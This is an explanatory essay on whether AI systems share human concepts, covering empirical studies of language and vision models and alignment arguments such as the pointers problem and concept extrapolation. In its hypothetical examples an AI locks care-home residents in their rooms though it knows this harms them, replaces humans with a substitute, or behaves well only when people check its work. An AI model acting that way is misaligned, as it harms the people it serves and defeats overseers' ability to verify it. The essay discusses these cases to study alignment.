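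Language models also differ from people in what they associate with abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list what came to mind for 293 nouns such as "justice". They sorted the answers into physical experience, emotions and inner states, social content, and associations between words. Compared with people, the models listed more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states.

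For each type of answer, the researchers then checked whether models used it for the same nouns as people did. The best model had an average correlation of 0.38 with people, and GPT-5.4 had 0.30. Two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97, partly because averaging over a group removes individual quirks. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

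When the researchers instead asked models to rate nouns on named dimensions, the best came within about 0.1 of the human ceiling, and larger models did better. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, on 766 words. It also found that larger models' ratings were closer to people's, but the improvement was uneven across dimensions. So models seem to have much of the relevant information but use it differently when nobody tells them which aspect of a word to consider.

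### Words, pictures and brains

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues more broadly that representations learned separately from text, pictures, sound and brain recordings share a structure. Unlike the Platonic hypothesis, it doesn't claim that this is the fundamental structure of reality.

Some of the best evidence on whether language models have human categories comes from matching words to pictures by comparing the similarities among words with the similarities among pictures. Suppose a program is given the pictures that go with "dog" and "fork", and must match two new words, "wolf" and "spoon", to two new pictures. If one new picture resembles the dog and the other resembles the fork, the program can match "wolf" to the first because text uses "wolf" much like "dog". In a study by Aho and colleagues, a program given about 21 such links chose the right one of two pairings about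 80% of the time, and about 90% of the time with 83 links. Another team used no known links and matched small photographs to ten category names with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

Other evidence in the paper is much weaker. Similarities between words in one set of word vectors correlated at only 0.086 with similarities in people's electrical brain responses to the same words. The paper also relies on linear maps that convert one representation into another, but such a map can change which items are neighbours, as it did with the penguin, the mallard and the seal.

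Some models' similarity judgements are also less consistent between names and pictures than people's are. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people's similarity ratings of named objects correlated at 0.729 with similarities derived from other people's judgements of photographs. GPT-4o's ratings of the same names correlated at about 0.5 with its own ratings of pictures.

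*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* attributes the shared structure to which things tend to occur together. People who describe a hike use the words "mountain", "trail" and "camping" because they come across these things together, and their photographs record the same combinations. But "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese text, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. Nobody has seen a dragon, so the structure must come partly from what people imagine and choose to record. Even ordinary photographs capture roughly the range of light that human eyes can see. The paper acknowledges that the agreement may therefore reflect human brains or conditions on Earth, and suggests testing this through comparisons with other species and experiments in simulated worlds.

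### A concept or only its usage?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argue that if one islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus won't understand them, because it knows nothing about coconuts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* replies that an octopus with a camera could match the structure of the messages to the structure of its pictures, and so work out what many of the words refer to. The matching experiments make this plausible, but because the octopus has a camera, the reply doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

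We can test a less demanding notion of concept without settling what the octopus understands. If a concept is whatever lets a learner decide new cases, then a model that had only memorised sentences about birds would fail when no sentence contained the answer. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* by asking about unfamiliar properties, such as whether lions have sesamoid bones if cats do. People are more convinced that all birds have a property when told that robins have it than when told that penguins do, so typicality affects how they generalise.

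The researchers compared 120 people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. GPT-3.5 missed many of the eleven human patterns tested, but GPT-4 reproduced most of them. GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of similar experiments, but the researchers generated new combinations of animals and vehicles, so it is unlikely to have memorized the individual answers.

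GPT-4's one notable failure was that it didn't capture how additional evidence can make people less confident in a conclusion. When people learn that flies have a property, they think that bees may have it too. If they then learn that orangutans also have it, they become less confident about bees, because the property no longer seems specific to insects.

Another test is whether a model's concepts stay the same across tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated similarities from lists of features, choices among three items and ratings of pairs. The similarities estimated for people were much the same in each task, whereas GPT-3's depended more on the task. Yet GPT-3's choices among three items accounted for 80% of the variation in the human distances from that task, so a good score on one task doesn't guarantee a stable concept.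 The contrast between rating and listing in *The Grounding Gap* suggests that models still had this problem in 2026.

Language models usually vary less than people in the examples they name for a category, which suggests that they don't simply imitate usage. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of each of 95 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools, and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. The answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data, and the models rarely gave the answers that people give second, such as "orange" and "tomato".

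Word frequency doesn't explain this. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers. Models whose training stages are public moved most towards the shared answers when developers trained them on examples of good replies. So models tend to give typical examples, as people do, but the tendency is stronger in models, partly because of how companies turn them into assistants.

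Disputed cases are harder to score because there may be no single human answer to match. One experiment used by Shani and colleagues lists the bat as an atypical bird. A model that left the bat out of its bird cluster would lose points, although most English speakers would also say that a bat is not a bird. Text also records several ways of sorting the same things. Cooks write about tomatoes as vegetables and botanists as fruit, so a model that predicts both kinds of text well has to learn both categories and when to use each. People also switch categories with the context, so a model that does the same may be matching us more closely.

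Text can only convey categories that people write about, though. A language model has probably been trained on far more English sentences about birds than Nage sentences about "flying animals", and most of its information about the Nage category may come from an anthropologist's description in English.

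## How close must the match be for an AI to act on human concepts?

People who tell an AI system "do not harm people" rely on it to apply "harm" to situations nobody described to it. Suppose a system that runs a care home has learned the word from examples such as burns, falls and wrong doses of medicine. These examples all fit the concept of bodily injury, but they also fit the concept of making people worse off in ways they would object to. Only the first concept would allow the system to prevent falls by locking residents in their rooms.

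Many AI safety researchers worry that an AI's concepts could match human ones on the training cases but differ on new ones. The AI applies its own concept of whatever an instruction mentions, so such a difference could change what it does in a new situation.

Where the two concepts disagree matters more than how often, because a system that makes plans doesn't choose them at random. Suppose it compares a million plans and wrongly classifies a thousand harmful ones as harmless. A random choice would have a 0.1% chance of landing on one of these. But the system picks the plan that best achieves its other goals, and ignoring harm often makes those goals easier to achieve, so the misjudged plans may be near the top of its list. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people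 use it as a target. Choosing the plan that scores best on an imperfect measure also favours plans for which the measure is wrong. A system that searches more extensively therefore needs a concept closer to ours.

### Which faces count as smiles?

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Magical Categories* (2008) that a powerful machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. If its training examples of smiles are photographs of smiling people, and its counterexamples are frowns, cats, a boat and a car, then a concept that includes molecular smiley faces fits the examples as well as one that excludes them.

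Yudkowsky supports this with the same kind of count as the ugly duckling theorem. A 256-by-256 black-and-white picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Without an inductive bias, a learner would need a label for every possible picture.

Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do and wouldn't be fooled by molecular pictures. But a machine can notice every difference between a molecular picture and a face and still put both in one category, because which things belong together depends on the purpose. Someone sorting artworks, for example, might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although it is only paint.

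Testing a network on new pictures may not reveal that it has learned the wrong concept. Yudkowsky tells a story, which may not be true, about a network that was trained to detect camouflaged tanks on 100 photographs and then classified another 100 perfectly. It failed when the Pentagon tried it. In both sets, all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

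The count can't show that a machine will draw the boundary in a different place than people do, because it applies equally to children, who learn what a smile is from far fewer than 2^65,536 examples. Where a machine draws the boundary depends on its biases and on what else it has learned. Current language models have read many descriptions of forced smiles and hidden sadness, and would probably not mistake a molecule for a happy person, so the example is less convincing than it was in 2008.

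Two of Yudkowsky's other points still hold. First, some new cases raise questions that people haven't yet answered. An AI couldn't learn whether switching off life support is murder from labelled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, because nobody labelling them would have had to consider it. Second, a machine with exactly our concept of a smile could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles, because the instruction to produce smiles names the wrong goal.

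### Caring about what we can't see

Telling the machine to make people happy would be better, but happiness is a latent variable, which people infer from smiles and other signs. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that most human values concern variables of this kind. We want other people to be happy, not just to look happy to us. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living well, even if they will never find out.

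A machine can't learn such values just by asking people which outcomes look better. Suppose it shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The machine may infer that people want mass killings to go unreported.

The variables we care about belong to our model of the world, which may be wrong. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine should do to help. Wentworth describes a dilemma in which a machine that uses the person's model may make bad predictions, but a better model may not include the things the person cares about. The *pointers problem* is to work out what in the world, if anything, each variable in the person's model corresponds to.

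The dilemma is less severe for trees than for ghosts, because "tree" refers to a pattern that a machine with a very different model could also find. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the machine is likely to have a variable that matches this pattern.

A machine can also use an accurate model of the world while tracking a person's mistaken one. Rane and colleagues give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. On some days she can reach the bakery only by walking through unlocked buildings, but she thinks they are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the buildings are unlocked will conclude she prefers fast food.

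An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose Alice goes to the bakery on the one day when the way is open, and to the restaurant on two days when it isn't. Suppose also that people who think both places are reachable go to their preferred one 90% of the time, and that we start with no opinion about what Alice prefers or knows.

| What Alice prefers | Chance of these trips if she knows the shortcut | Chance if she doesn't |
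|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who considers only the middle column gives the bakery a 10% chance of being her favourite, while one who considers both columns gives it about 83%.

Rane and colleagues tested both kinds of observer on simulated people walking through simple mazes. In the version that matched Alice's situation, the observer that ignored people's concepts was confident but wrong, and the one that took them into account was right. The guesses of 100 people who watched the same routes were much closer to those of the successful observer. That observer only had to allow for Alice's mistake, not share it. But the mazes offered just two ways of seeing the situation, and a real machine would have to work out the possibilities for itself.

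### A machine that sees only quantum fields

In a thought experiment that takes the pointers problem to an extreme, a machine predicts everything by calculating the behaviour of quantum fields. It can predict what people will do, but its model has no variable for a person. *Concept Extrapolation*, a series of posts with the same title as the paper by Franklin and colleagues, also mentions defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields as an extreme case.

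This machine might fail to follow instructions even though it could simulate someone looking at a plan and predict whether they would call it harmful. It has to learn which part of its calculation to use as the answer. If it trained by predicting the verdicts of a human judge, it might have learned to predict the sound waves at the spot where the judge sat. Those predictions would no longer match what a person would say once the judge left the room.

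Critics reply that a machine trained on many books by many authors would constantly have to work out people's opinions from its calculations. A trick that depended on one place would fail on new books, and developers would notice. No real computer could run such a machine, either. Real systems have limited memory and computing power, so summaries such as "person" are useful in them. The example shows that accurate prediction doesn't require human concepts, but it doesn't show that real systems are likely to do without them.

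Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, considers a case where human concepts have no faithful translation into an advanced AI's own terms. The AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what they meant. If its goal were to keep humans around, it might replace us with something that fit its own concept of "human". Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right to expect such alien concepts.

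Yudkowsky answered in the comments that an AI might well share our concept of an electron, but would be less likely to share concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand". A system with no experience of effort might instead sort problems by which of seven methods worked on them. Yudkowsky thinks human values depend heavily on such concepts. Another commenter replied that what a species finds easy to understand is also a fact about that species, which an outsider could learn by studying it.

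The AI researcher Nora Belrose questions whether this debate needs the natural abstraction hypothesis. She finds it unclear what it would mean for the hypothesis to be true or false, and would rather ask directly how likely AI systems are to generalize in catastrophic ways. Their behaviour so far gives her no reason to expect this. Her objection that the hypothesis is unclear is weaker now that the theorem about natural latents gives exact conditions under which one agent's variable translates into another's, though it is still hard to say whether "harm" meets those conditions.

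Belrose's appeal to past behaviour faces a version of Goodman's riddle. The same record supports both "AI systems extend our concepts sensibly" and "AI systems extend our concepts sensibly when people can check the result". We have no reason to think that examining an emerald affects its colour, but an AI system gets corrected only when someone checks its work, so the second generalisation deserves more attention than "grue" does.

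### Knowing a concept and using it

A capable system could learn human concepts as facts about people even if it didn't think in those terms itself. One commenter on Wentworth's post argues that any system that predicts human behaviour well will probably represent human values, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. The same commenter sees little reason to expect the system's own goals to resemble those values.

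The care home's system might therefore answer correctly that locking up residents harms them, and lock them up anyway, because the measure it uses to choose plans counts only injuries. Asking it more questions about harm wouldn't reveal this. We would have to see what it does when its measure and our concept rank plans differently, or find the part of the system that represents our concept and test whether changing that part changes the system's choices.

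Yudkowsky also separates the problem of whether an AI has a concept that matches a goal from the problem of getting it to pursue that goal. He doubts that current training methods can reliably make an AI pursue any goal its builders choose, even if it has the matching concept, and guesses that more of the disagreement is about the second problem.

Still, human-like representations may make it easier to learn what people value. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports that models with more human-like representations learned human values with less feedback and took fewer harmful actions along the way.

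### When the features come apart

Even people's concepts can stop working when the world changes. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that learned this definition and arrests heart surgeons for killing their transplant patients. For most of history, a stopped heart, permanent unconsciousness and decay of the brain occurred together, so nobody had to decide which of them mattered. When surgeons learned to restart hearts, people had to choose, and most now define death by the brain. If doctors could one day rebuild brains, the definition would have to change again.

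Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. He proposes to remedy it with *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. The system first has to generate several concepts that fit its training data, then choose among them or ask people which one they meant. A simple video game shows why the first step matters. Agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. An agent that had kept both "reach the coin" and "go right" as possible goals could have asked which one people meant.

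If nobody is available to answer, Armstrong suggests a cautious compromise. Suppose a machine has seen videos of happy people, and it is unclear whether it should make people happy or make such videos. It has 100 units of resources, and uses x to make people happy and 100 − x to make videos. If a unit achieves as much for either goal, the machine could maximise log(x) + log(100 − x). This total is highest at x = 50 and falls without limit as either amount approaches zero. The machine would waste half its resources on videos but still make many people happy.

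Dividing resources among candidate concepts works only if one of them is close to what people meant. A machine that had thought of only "make videos" and "make smiley faces" would divide its resources between two useless goals. Asking people which concept they meant is also harder when the concept is complicated and abstract, because the machine can't display it as easily as an image classifier can show someone a picture of a coin.

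In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that some concepts extend to new situations in one clear way, while others could extend in several. If people disagree about what "liberty" means in a new situation, there is no single human concept for an AI to match, and someone has to decide whose version it should follow.

### Alien, then human, then alien again?

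Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has conjectured that the concepts in AI systems become more human-like as the systems approach human ability and less so beyond it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes his reasoning. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models can't represent the right concepts, so they rely on confused substitutes. Near human ability, the concepts become clear and familiar. Past that point, Olah expects them to stay clear but become alien.

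Olah's evidence for the middle of this curve was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, which missed the cow-shaped mug's resemblance to a cow, so people can understand a network's features without sharing its categories.

Later evidence is mixed. Larger language models give words ratings closer to people's, which fits the rising part of the curve. However, Colin and colleagues found that people had more trouble understanding the features of recent general-purpose vision networks than those of an older type. In the silhouette test, most models were more accurate than people, but few of these made the same errors as people. This resembles the falling part, though the test covers only one narrow skill. A system can far exceed human ability at one task and fall below it at another, so there may be a separate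 curve for each kind of concept.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the conjecture, predicts such differences. Once a system can reliably recognise dogs, there may be no better way to do so than by the features people use, so its concept of a dog should stay familiar. But people have replaced their concepts in physics many times since ancient Greece, and a more capable system would probably replace them again. The essay also predicts new concepts for specialised purposes, just as the inventors of chess needed the concept of a pawn.

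An AI that has concepts humans lack won't necessarily be worse at following instructions. Doctors who knew about germs had a concept their predecessors lacked, and it helped them follow the rule not to harm patients. They could also explain to patients why they washed their hands. The danger is greater if an AI's reasons depend on concepts that nobody can explain to us, because we would then struggle to check whether its idea of harm still matched ours.

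### Can a partial match be worse than none?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied how closely a model's similarity structure must match people's for it to learn a new category from a few examples. In their theory, a teacher tells a student where a new object belongs by answering questions such as "is it more like a robin or a bat?" The student interprets each answer using its own similarity structure, which disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction ε of such questions.

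If a student and teacher disagree on a fraction ε of questions, each of the teacher's answers gives the student 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits of useful information. With perfect agreement, each answer gives one bit. At 10% disagreement it gives 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. At 25% the student needs more than five times as many, and at 50% the answers are useless. Above 50% they become useful again, because a student that knows it disagrees with the teacher 90% of the time can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time.

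The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve. But its worst point is chance-level agreement, which most people would call no match at all, and the "low" match that does well is a systematic reversal.

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. The models that matched people best learned best from a few examples, followed by those that matched least. Those with near-average matches did worst. The table shows a similar pattern in the percentage of unusual pictures that the five models in each group classified correctly.

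| Pictures | Closest match to people | Average match | Least match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

So a partial match can go with worse performance than a poor one, but perhaps not for the reason the theory gives. The study compared models with the average model, not with chance, and didn't show that the models least like people had reversed people's similarity judgments. Particular designs may also explain part of the curve. All the BEiT models matched people very poorly but learned well from few examples, while nearly all the small MobileNet models had a low-to-medium match and learned poorly. The researchers corrected their correlations for ImageNet accuracy, but the groups in the table could still differ in other ways.

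How closely a model matched people accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example per category. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures used to measure the match. Muttenthaler and colleagues provide better evidence that a closer match itself helps. They changed the match within the same network by fine-tuning it on human judgements, and the network then learned better from single examples.

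People chose the correct answers in all these tests. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that for problems such as protein folding, where human representations help little, a model should match the laws of physics instead. A system that designs medicines may therefore need concepts unlike ours to predict what a molecule will do, but still need human ones to judge whether its effect on a patient counts as harm.
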